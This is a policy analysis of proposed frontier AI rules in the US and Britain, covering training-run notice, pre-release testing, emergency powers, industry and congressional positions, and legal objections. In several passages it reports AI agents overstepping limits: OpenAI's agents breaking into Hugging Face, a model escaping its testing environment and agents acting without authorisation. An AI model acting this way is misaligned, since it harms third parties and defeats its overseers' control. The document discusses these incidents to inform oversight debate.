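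The October draft offers much stronger protection against a hostile administration, because a judge who owes Commerce no deference decides before any restriction takes effect. In the invented case, though, the developer could release the model while the judge was still deciding. The temporary restriction in Anthropic's June framework seems a better compromise. Officials could block the release on day 30, but would have to lift the block if they could not soon persuade a judge. Congress could add such a deadline to Section 8 by having courts review provisional orders within, say, two weeks. The judge would need technical advice from someone who worked for neither the developer nor the department.

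## Which companies and politicians support these measures, and on what terms?

Most leading developers and the American and British governments accept testing before release as long as it is voluntary. They agree much less about compulsory testing, notice of training runs and a power to stop a model. In the United States, support for a law also depends on whether it would override existing state rules.

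### Notice of training runs

Notice of training runs is the least burdensome of the three measures, yet few American companies or politicians ask for it. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would have developers share measurements of how much AI is speeding up their research, but would not make them announce a training run. In September, the company also asked Congress to require prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officials would then hear sooner about an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, but not about a powerful model still in training.

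Anthropic comes closer, since Amodei proposed in his November essay that companies be required to assess risks when they begin training a new frontier model. If a company had to send that assessment to officials, it would serve as notice.

In Europe, developers must notify the Commission, but signing the AI Act's Code of Practice in 2025 was voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, though Google warned that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

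President Trump revoked the only American rule that required notice of training runs, and no major bill would restore it in the same form. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to register with the Commerce Department. Officials would then know which companies train very large models, but not when the next training run starts.

### Access before release

OpenAI has asked for mandatory government testing, provided the testers cannot block a release. In June its chief executive, Sam Altman, urged lawmakers not to require approval before release and to fund testing at the Commerce Department instead, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*.

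OpenAI's position hardened after its agents broke into Hugging Face. On 9 September Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, called for mandatory national rules in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026). AI that speeds up AI development, he wrote, "demands more than voluntary commitments" (quoted in The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, 2026). Stanciuc's summary of OpenAI's proposals includes "mandatory alignment-evaluation gates before deployment". Such a gate might only require the developer to run the evaluation. If the model also had to pass, and officials judged whether it had, OpenAI would be asking for something close to the approvals Altman had opposed three months earlier.

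Anthropic also wants compulsory outside testing. After the government forced Claude Fable 5 offline in June, the company promised officials earlier access to its best models.

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements with CAISI in May 2026. Meta had no such agreement at that point, but it attended the administration's August briefing on the voluntary framework. These companies' cooperation with a voluntary scheme is weak evidence that they would support a law requiring them to take part.

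### Emergency powers

Anthropic has gone furthest in asking for a power to stop dangerous models, although its proposals differ on who should use it. Its October draft bill gave the decision to a federal judge, while Amodei's November essay described an administrative process.

OpenAI does not want CAISI to have such a power. In September a senior OpenAI executive endorsed the independent reviews in the FRONTIER Act, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model, but endorsing the reviews does not necessarily mean supporting that section.

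Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI have not committed to an emergency power in any agreement they have signed in the United States.

### What the companies want in return

Companies want one set of rules. OpenAI's Lehane argues in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) that differing state laws are hard for regulators to enforce and divert money from safety work, especially at small companies. OpenAI would accept state laws that match one another on safety frameworks, incident reports and independent audits. It does not want states to run highly technical reviews or make decisions about national security.

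Developers also want protection from sudden orders. Lehane published that piece on 15 July, six days after the administration let OpenAI release GPT-5.6 to everyone. It says the testing had taught laboratories that they need a "consistent and repeatable approach", and it objects to "an undefined federal process" and to the patchwork of state laws. A published procedure with a deadline would let a company plan a launch. It would also give the company grounds to complain if officials treated a rival more leniently.

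The other benefit is official recognition. If federal agencies could use only evaluated systems, as OpenAI's blueprint proposes, companies whose systems CAISI had evaluated could keep selling to the government, while others could not. Recognition may also matter to investors, since The Star reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public. It would not protect the companies in court, because the blueprint rejects "blanket safe harbors", or general immunity from lawsuits for companies that follow the rules.

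### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

On 29 September 2026, Trump met AI executives at the White House, and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Microsoft did not sign. Trump published the commitment as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

The accord has four points. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes them as four layers of oversight, with internal and external audits and scrutiny by the company's board. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, gives more detail:

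- Companies adopt internal controls to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended.
- They give the staff responsible for oversight enough power to stop models from hacking into systems.
- Outside auditors assess the company.
- An independent committee of the board reviews reports on how well the controls are working.

None of these points requires a company to announce a training run, give officials a model or obey an order to withdraw one. The accord also has no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

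The arrangement resembles how listed companies check their accounts, with internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of directors. But the law sets standards for those accounts and punishes executives who falsify them, while a company that ignored its auditor under the accord would break only a promise. Internal controls also work only if managers act on the findings. Duball notes a *New York Times* report, published around the time of the signing, that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face break-in.

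Some signatories treated the accord as provisional. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it "a start", and Amodei said the ways to deal with AI's risks "are still under discussion". Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, who had criticised the June shutdown as disguised licensing, welcomes the accord in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026) as a path to self-regulation that leaves other questions open.

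### The White House and the Clayton task force

The administration wants government access before release to stay voluntary. Trump still opposes federal legislation, according to Duball, and told reporters that the models' complexity makes it "very hard" for outsiders to get into them. He expects the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to catch people who misuse AI. That approach deals with crimes after they happen and offers little protection against a model that causes harm without a human criminal, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

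Officials are still open to stronger tools. The Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic in June, and Open Magazine reports that the White House was considering making the accord legally binding. The White House could do some of this without Congress, for example by writing the commitments into federal contracts, though that would bind only companies that want government business.

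By October a federal task force under Jay Clayton, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, was working out how the government should deal with frontier developers. Its work could turn the voluntary arrangements into a more regular system, or leave each dispute to be negotiated separately, as in June.

### The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House on 23 July. Their reasons, given in Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), differ in ways that help explain the bill.

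Obernolte, the lead Republican, wants "clear rules of the road" for developers. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, likes that the bill covers only a handful of companies and spares start-ups "unnecessary federal red tape". Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, emphasized the danger more. An advanced model had just broken out of its developer's testing environment, and Houchin said such incidents should not "stay behind closed doors".

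Lori Trahan, the lead Democrat, presents the bill as combining independent oversight with a single national standard. Scott Peters of California also objected to a "fifty-state patchwork". Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia called the situation "a four-alarm fire" and said the bill was imperfect, but he wanted something that could pass this year. He described it as "only the first step", while Franklin defended it for its limits.

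Republican leaders in the House showed little energy for such oversight. Speaker Mike Johnson preferred a "partnership" with AI companies (Gold and Wu, 2026, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*). At the end of September, he said that the technology had made the House's earlier AI proposals obsolete and that consensus was "elusive".

The Senate Commerce Committee held its own bipartisan talks. Gold and Wu report that OpenAI was the talks' strongest supporter, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared that the result would let the industry regulate itself. So OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about particular bills, even though both say they want binding federal rules.

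### The bargain over state laws

Pre-emption of state laws is the main thing Congress can offer the companies. A federal law could set minimum duties and let states add to them, or it could replace the state laws and set the maximum too. Developers mostly want the state laws replaced. Many safety groups will accept only a federal minimum, or want much stronger federal duties in exchange for giving up the state laws.

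In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In June 2026 the six representatives who later introduced the FRONTIER Act released a draft of another bill, the Great American AI Act. Mollenkamp reports in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* that the draft would for three years have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still have regulated how people use and deploy AI. California would have lost part of its law on marking AI-generated content and its rule that developers publish summaries of their training data.

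Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could still enforce the new federal standards. But the draft did not distinguish between federalising a law and pre-empting it.

The draft federal rules would have been weaker than the state ones in some ways and stronger in others. They gave developers 15 days to report a safety incident unless the risk was imminent, while New York's law gives them 72 hours. But they also called for outside verification twice a year, where Illinois will require one audit. They allowed penalties of up to $1 million a day, compared with New York's maximum of $1 million for a first violation.

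Opponents worried most that states would lose the power to pass new laws. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn a floor into "a federal ceiling" and called pre-emption a "generational mistake". His group ran advertisements against the draft in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk, but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, generally supported the effort but thought the audits were too aggressive and worried about trade secrets.

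Recent events support Carson's point about speed. Fortune (2026) reported that in August OpenAI asked California to add rules to SB 53, which it had originally opposed. In September OpenAI backed four more California bills, and Governor Newsom signed two of them while Congress was still arguing. OpenAI supports state laws as a step toward a federal one. Under what it calls "reverse federalism," states pass similar laws, Congress adopts their common core, and the federal version then replaces them.

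Fatima Faisal Khan, in the Institute for Security and Technology's analysis of OpenAI's blueprint, warns that Congress can pre-empt state laws in a day, while CAISI will need years to develop its tests and hire people to run them. Pre-empting those laws first would leave a period with no working rules. OpenAI says pre-emption should come with a comprehensive federal framework "in place", but Congress would have to decide whether that means enacted or in operation. It could avoid the gap by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal one is operating.

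The June draft would have created a similar problem after three years, when CAISI's testing authority and the pre-emption of state law were both due to expire. If Congress had renewed neither, the states would have regained their powers only when CAISI lost its authority.

### The new Congress

Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January 2027, but they are divided on these measures. Trahan accepts some pre-emption of state laws, while others in the party see those laws as the only working protection. Senator Richard Blumenthal has joined the Republican Josh Hawley on a much tougher bill that would make testing compulsory.

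Democrats' majorities will let them choose which bills get a hearing and demand documents, including the voluntary framework that the White House has kept secret. Passing a law is harder because Trump can veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. A new statute therefore probably needs either the president's agreement or many Republican votes, so it is likely to still include some pre-emption.

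### The British government

Britain's government supports testing but does not want to require it. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal duty to test frontier models before release, Constantin (2026) reports in *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*. He told the BBC that Britain might pass such a law and then find it had "lost access to the frontier models". He also said that no country could pass such a law on its own.

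According to the *Guardian*, officials fear that UK AISI could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator is created. The institute depends on the companies' goodwill for that access, so a law that annoyed them might leave it knowing less about their models than it does today.

That risk is real, but Reynolds gave no example of a company threatening to leave. The EU has taken the same risk, but its much larger market gives it more bargaining power than Britain would have alone. Liam Byrne, a Labour MP, replied that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain. Days earlier, Blaise Metreweli, the head of the intelligence service MI6, had called for testing before release to become the norm. That could happen without a law, so Metreweli and Reynolds may disagree less than they seem to.

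### Public opinion

The public is more willing to accept rules than most of these politicians are. In a spring 2025 Gallup poll of about 3,100 American adults, 80% preferred keeping rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, while 9% preferred developing AI as fast as possible even with fewer rules.

In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published a survey of about 3,500 people in March 2025. Of the respondents, 88% thought it important for the government or regulators to have the power to stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm to the public.

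Gallup's result is more informative because its question mentioned a downside. People can easily agree that someone should stop serious harm when the question leaves out who decides and on what evidence. Neither survey asked about notice or preview, and both came before Claude Mythos and the summer's break-ins, so they show that people generally want rules but little about which ones they would choose.

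### Positions by measure

| Who | Notice of training runs | Access before release | Emergency power | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Would report AI's role in research, but not each run | Compulsory testing | Testers should not block a release | One national standard that replaces state laws |
| Anthropic | Risk assessment when training begins | Compulsory outside testing | Yes | A court or a well-defined process to prevent abuse |
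| Google and Microsoft | Signed the EU code | Agreements with CAISI | Unclear | Voluntary in the United States so far |
| xAI | Signed the EU code's safety chapter | Agreement with CAISI | Unclear | Voluntary in the United States so far |
| Meta | Refused the EU code | Attended the briefing on the federal framework | Unclear | Voluntary in the United States so far |
| Trump administration | Revoked Biden's rule | Voluntary | Has used export controls | No new federal law |
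| FRONTIER Act sponsors | Registration of large developers | Private evaluators for the largest developers | Yes, for imminent catastrophic risk | A national standard that replaces some state laws |
| Hawley and Blumenthal | No separate duty | Compulsory testing | Ban on deployment if a developer does not comply | A permanent oversight system to follow |
| British government | No duty | By agreement | None proposed | Keeping access to American models |

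## Why do some critics reject even notice and preview?

Few prominent critics reject every measure. Most object to making developers wait for approval, and many accept voluntary testing. Castro (2026), in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, opposes any requirement to get permission before release but wants Congress to give CAISI more money for voluntary testing. Kristian Stout takes a similar view in ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), welcoming the June order because it kept review voluntary.

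The Cato Institute's Londoño welcomed the companies' voluntary Joint Commitment. In November, in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026), Londoño even saw room for a light-touch law, since anything stricter would have to survive Trump's veto. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues, however, that the Joint Commitment will work only if backed by binding enforcement or federal oversight.

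David Sacks and Elon Musk came closest to rejecting everything. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* calls their side the "My Offer Is Nothing" faction. In May, according to Lawfare, Sacks phoned Trump on the morning Trump was due to sign the order, and Trump called off the signing about three hours beforehand. Yet Sacks praised the version Trump signed in June because it "expressly forbids" a licensing regime (NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight*). Sacks therefore accepts a voluntary preview but opposes most legal duties. In September he told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

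### What critics predicted in 2023

Biden's reporting rule drew much fiercer opposition than its contents seemed to justify. The Washington Times (2023) reported that technology companies and free-market groups said it could stifle innovation and hold America back in the AI race. *Reactions to the Executive Order* (Mowshowitz, 2023) collected the responses. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute warned of a "regulatory cage", a Forbes column called the order "regulation run amok", and some opponents talked of suing. The AI researcher Andrew Ng was more worried about how officials would later carry out the order. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who favour open models, were cautiously positive, partly because no open project came near the reporting threshold.

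Mowshowitz thought most of the alarm was out of proportion. The order mainly required reports, and a company training something harmless could report it in a few lines. Mowshowitz agreed that rules often grow but did not expect these to become a serious burden. Mowshowitz joked that some critics seemed to have read an order that had "travelled back in time from a possible 2026".

The critics were partly right about 2026. The government restricted frontier models that year, but it used export controls, under a president who had revoked Biden's rule. In July 2026, Mowshowitz wrote in *Fable 6 The Return of the King* that a developer probably needed sign-off from several "veto points, starting with Commerce and the Pentagon".

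Two less dramatic predictions were more accurate. Mowshowitz warned that more efficient training might force governments to lower the 10^26 threshold, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below it. A reader commenting on the survey predicted that Biden's order would matter mostly because it brought terms such as "compute thresholds" into government. California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both use the order's 10^26 threshold.

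### Does voluntary review grow into licensing?

Thierer called Trump's August framework a "de facto licensing regime". Nolan reported that he also said the administration seemed destined to produce "something far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration had.

Some critics object to the incentives that early access creates. Officials who see a model early will sometimes find something alarming, and they will take the blame if they stay silent and an attack follows, so they will ask the company to wait. The company will agree because it needs their goodwill for its next model. After a few such cases, no company will release a model without asking first.

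China offers a precedent. According to the James Madison Institute, the country's algorithm registry began as a light requirement that applied after a product's release. Registration became licensing when regulators started withholding approval until they were satisfied that a model was safe and adhered to "core socialist values".

In June 2026, something similar seemed to happen in Washington within weeks. When Trump signed his order, CSIS saw little appetite for regulation, but by the end of the month the government had forced Claude Fable 5 offline and OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 to approved users. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* puts the number of approved organisations at about 20, with no public list and no way to apply. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the order had created an involuntary licensing system whose requirements nobody knew,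 not even the administration.

Lawmakers' proposals have also grown. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), in November California announced plans for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside laboratories, and Representative Trahan updated the FRONTIER Act to cover catastrophic risk from AI that improves itself.

Other evidence counts against the prediction. Britain has tested models by agreement without acquiring a veto, and its business secretary has just refused to make testing compulsory. California requires developers to file reports but not to get the state's approval. In the Fable case, the government acted after a warning from Amazon and used a power that didn't depend on notice or preview, so it could have done the same without the June order.

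The best reply comes from one of the critics, Londoño, who considers the White House's approach arguably worse than a formal "FDA for AI" because a drug regulator must at least give technical reasons, follow a known procedure and answer to Congress. He therefore wants a statute that limits what officials can do. Opponents of any law can answer that written limits may not hold. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) points out that the section of Trump's order that rules out compulsory licensing also creates the framework for it. But a statute, unlike the order, could restrict export controls and give companies a right to sue. Companies would not gain these protections by refusing to share information.

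### Do the rules protect the largest companies?

After Amodei published his proposals in November, Sacks alleged regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. He wrote that risk assessments and audits are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", while businesses that build many small custom models cannot (VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* makes the same argument about checks before release, and cites the request for federal licensing that OpenAI's Sam Altman made to the Senate in 2023.

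The charge is weak against notice, which costs little. The Commerce Department expected Biden's rule to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies. Split evenly among 15, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly $67,000 at $200 an hour. That expense is negligible for any company that can afford a training run of 10^26 operations.

Preview can cost developers much more than notice because it delays release. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2026), argues that a frontier model earns healthy margins for only a few months before competitors catch up. If that period lasts four months, a full 30-day review takes up a quarter of it. A large developer can rely on income from its other products during the review, but a start-up with one model may run out of money.

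Lawmakers can exempt start-ups by setting thresholds for revenue or spending. In October Sacks objected that Anthropic's draft bill would treat models above 10^25 operations as frontier models and eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that he also said some of its ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies". Anthropic's June framework had added financial tests that few start-ups would meet. The drawback of exempting small companies is that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially ones that anyone can download and modify, as VandeHei and Allen note.

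The events of 2026 only partly support the charge of regulatory capture. The companies whose releases the government held up, Anthropic and OpenAI, were the two that had asked most loudly for rules. The August framework left out open-weight models, and some observers told Nolan that this could help companies trying to catch up with the leaders. But smaller developers can fairly complain about who gets a say, because officials briefed only a handful of firms.

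Early access can also distort competition among customers. In *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*, Wayne Crews of the Competitive Enterprise Institute worries about officials choosing "trusted partners". A security company they chose might get a new model weeks before its rivals. Published criteria and an open application process would reduce that advantage.

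### How much time would China gain?

When Trump called off the May signing, he said the order might get in the way of America's lead over China. Castro adds that foreign developers would carry on, and that anyone could download their open-weight models. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that June's restrictions could help Chinese companies win in foreign sales as well as in development.

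How serious this is depends on the length of the delay and the size of the lead. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, as about six months behind OpenAI's equivalent. The security researcher Bruce Schneier assumed in June that open models were less than a year behind (Schneier on Security's *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves* (2026)). The table also includes a three-month lead, in case the gap is now smaller.

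| Delay | Days | Share of a six-month lead | Share of a three-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6's limited release | 13 | 7% | 14% |
| Fable 5's shutdown | 18 | 10% | 20% |
| Full review under the June order | 30 | 16% | 33% |
| Review in the May draft | 90 | 49% | 99% |

A 90-day review could thus have cancelled out a three-month lead in what the public can use. A 30-day review is a much smaller setback, but still a real one. If every American release comes 30 days late, the public lead is 30 days shorter, but it does not keep shrinking with each new model unless the review also slows the company's research. That could happen under the August framework, which reportedly limits employees' use of a model during its review.

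Notice does not delay a release. If preview causes a short delay, it also postpones the day when a Chinese company can start distilling the new model. Ben Lorica, who is generally wary of new regulation, calls short delays to finish safety tests "a reasonable compromise" (Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*).

Restricting who can buy a model is far more expensive than postponing its release. Ball points out that nobody builds $100 billion data centres to serve 100 approved companies. Helen Toner of Georgetown's CSET wrote in an article on Encode's website that barriers to release lengthen the time when a company has a powerful model to itself and independent experts cannot examine it.

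### Can officials be trusted with early access?

Companies fear that oversight will expose their secrets, a concern NetChoice raised about the audits in the Great American AI Act. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI thought going without independent checks was riskier, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Governments can also limit what they collect. A useful notice has to include a training run's size, dates and security arrangements but not its methods, and officials can test a model on the developer's own computers without taking a copy of the weights.

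A government might also use a new model for spying or attack. The NSA, whose director decides which models qualify for review, both protects American networks and breaks into foreign ones. A model that finds unknown software flaws would help with both. With a month's head start, the agency could keep the flaws it found for its own use instead of telling the software's makers. Much of the testing is classified, so the model's developer might never find out.

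Preview adds little to this danger, since the agency could buy the same model after its release. But during that extra month, no one else can use the model to find and repair the flaws. Congress could put a civilian agency in charge, as Trahan wants, forbid the use of a previewed model in intelligence operations, and require officials to log every query.

The objection with the most evidence is that companies' releases may come to depend on political favour. The James Madison Institute argues that an administration able to hold up a company's revenue can extract concessions. Castro asks readers to imagine the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic if the government could easily have held up all the company's releases. A month later, the Commerce Department did stop two of them. According to Steptoe, Ball could not tell whether this was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security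 hawkery".

A company that refuses a preview can still face export controls and lose government contracts. Previews would be safer if officials had to publish their standard, apply it to every equally capable model and defend their decisions in court. Critics are right to distrust promises of fair treatment until such rules exist.

### Compelled reports and free speech

When a law makes a company publish information, American courts treat it as a regulation of speech. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain that the result often depends on which test a judge applies:

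- Under strict scrutiny, the law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Few laws pass.
- *Central Hudson* (1980) covers commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
- *Zauderer* (1985) covers factual, uncontroversial information about a product or service. The duty must be reasonably related to a substantial interest and not too burdensome. Most laws pass.

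Judges have been narrowing the last category. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a California law requiring notices in crisis pregnancy centres, partly because abortion is a controversial subject. AEI's *Transparently Unconstitutional* (2024) describes *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, found that a law requiring social media companies to report how they handle hate speech and misinformation was probably unconstitutional. The same court also blocked a law that made online services assess and report risks to children. But in 2019 it had upheld a local rule requiring shops to warn customers about radiation from mobile phones.

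A case about training data will test how this applies to AI. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of the data they train on. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law but used the stricter *Central Hudson* test and said xAI might eventually win. The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November and had not ruled ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

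California's supporters compare these summaries to ingredient labels, which state facts without expressing an opinion (Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, 2026). Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that even lawsuits that fail could pause such laws unpredictably while models keep improving.

A November ruling on climate reports suggests which disclosure rules the Ninth Circuit may allow. Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* says the court let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked it from requiring reports on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk. By analogy, a duty to report the size and date of a training run looks fairly safe, and a confidential notice to officials is probably safer still because the company doesn't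 have to tell the public anything. SB 53's public assessments of catastrophic risk are more open to challenge because they require a company to make judgments on a disputed subject.

Blocking a release raises a harder legal question because the First Amendment forbids most prior restraint, meaning government orders that stop someone from speaking in advance. In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers. Castro compares AI models to publishing and speech. If courts agreed, a licence or an emergency order would be hard to defend, but a preview that leaves the developer free to release the model would not. However, courts could just as easily treat a model that carries out cyberattacks as a tool rather than as speech.

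A voluntary scheme can still violate the First Amendment if officials back it with threats. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing speech on the government's behalf. The Cato Institute worries that supposedly voluntary standards, combined with audits and disclosure, could push developers to narrow the lawful speech their models produce. It suggests limiting the standards to a list of catastrophic harms.

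### Trade secrets and searches

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property without compensation, and that property can include trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a pesticide maker objected to regulators disclosing data it had given them. The Supreme Court ruled that the company had no claim over data it had submitted knowing that officials might disclose it, but might have one over data it had submitted when the law promised secrecy.

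A duty to notify officials in confidence about future training runs would be easier to defend than AB 2013, California's training data transparency law. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, notes that AB 2013 covers models released before legislators passed it, which helps xAI's case. xAI also claims that it cannot comply without giving away secrets, but OpenAI and Anthropic have already published general summaries of their training data, which weakens that claim. SB 53 lets companies remove trade secrets from what they publish.

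The Fourth Amendment limits searches of businesses as well as homes. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld a law that made banks report large cash transactions, a helpful precedent for requiring notice. Inspections are harder to defend. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the court struck down a rule that hotels show their guest registers to police on demand, because owners had no chance to challenge the demand first.

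*New York v. Burger* (1987) allows some inspections without a warrant in closely regulated industries, such as vehicle dismantling. The Supreme Court said in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) that it had recognised only four such industries, so AI developers would probably not qualify. A law that compels access should therefore let a company contest a demand before a neutral official or judge, except in an emergency.

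### Is existing law enough?

Castro argues that the law already punishes fraud, defamation and other harms after they happen. Castro also argues that hackers succeed mainly because important systems run on insecure software, and that the government should repair those systems instead of holding back AI. Lorica also prefers to apply existing law to particular uses of AI, but would require laboratories to report serious incidents with internal models and give outside evaluators meaningful access.

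Rules on use work best when a person misuses a model and the police can find that person. They are much weaker for open-weight models. Mowshowitz argued in 2023 that once anyone can download a model, telling people what they may not do with it will not stop them. To enforce such rules, a government might have to monitor what millions of people ask their models to do, which is far more intrusive than watching a few very large training runs. Harm can also occur without an outside user asking for it, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

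Liability gives developers a reason to be careful, but government preview could complicate that liability. In *Cato’s Londoño* (Cato Institute, 2026), Londoño asks whether a developer that made a false safety claim would still be liable if the government had cleared its model. Congress could settle this by stating that a government test is no defence in court.

Castro's own remedy, repairing insecure software, also depends on early warning of what a new model can find.

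## Why do other critics say notice and preview are not enough?

Many safety advocates welcome notice and preview but point out that a company could comply with both and still release a dangerous model. They disagree about what to add. Some want a government veto over releases, some want victims to be able to sue, and some want the largest training runs to stop.

### Compulsory testing, a veto and licensing

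Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group, applauded Trump's June order and asked Congress to make the order's protections mandatory, according to Rocco's *New Executive Order Strengthens AI Oversight and Cybersecurity as Technology Advances*. Three weeks before the order, the group had proposed a stricter design in its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026). It called for reviewing any developer that spent $100 million a year on computing for frontier training or earned $500 million a year from AI. Reviewers would test whether models could help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons as well as hacking.

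Under that plan, a developer that wanted federal contracts would need a "greenlight" for release. A company without government business could have ignored this, so the group also asked for a permanent Commerce Department office with power to impose penalties. Reviewers from an agency in a legal or contract dispute with a developer would have to stand aside, which would have kept Pentagon reviewers from assessing Anthropic's models at the time. The letter called checks before release "necessary but insufficient", because unauthorised users had got into Claude Mythos Preview while Anthropic was still withholding it from the public.

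After the summer's break-ins, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, wrote to the Senate. They wanted the government, not the companies, to set binding safety standards. They also wanted compulsory independent audits and more examination of models before companies use them internally.

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three proposals that would let the government block a model. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer announced the outline of the SAFE AI Act (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service, and Representative Lori Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act. The comparison below draws on *The strongest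 AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| Proposal | Who tests | What a developer needs before release | Sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators working inside companies | A model that meets government safety standards | Two Democrats, one Republican |
| MONITOR Act | Private verification organisations | Government approval | A Democrat |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Private verification organisations | No binding federal standard | A Democrat |

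Only the MONITOR Act is openly a licensing law. The SAFE AI Act could work much like one if officials decided case by case whether a model met the standards. It would also reach further, because evaluators would test models before internal use.

### Does information change anything by itself?

The September letter argued that transparency "will continue to fall short" without binding standards. Events at OpenAI give this some support. Staff noticed unauthorised activity by the company's agents in late May, yet the agents broke into Hugging Face about six weeks later. Staff who saw the warning signs did not have to stop the work, and neither would officials who received a similar warning under a rule that required only notice.

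But information has sometimes been enough. OpenAI fixed the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent within one business day, though no law required it to. In the Fable case, officials acted the day after they heard Amazon's warning. They were already willing to act and needed a fair way to decide whether the flaw was serious.

How well a duty to act works depends on the standard that triggers it. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), requires testing but sets no pass mark. The Institute for Security and Technology found that even OpenAI's milder blueprint relies on things that do not exist yet, including ways to measure loss of control and a body of certified assessors. If Congress imposed a pass mark now, officials would have to rely heavily on their own judgment, which is what companies complained about in June.

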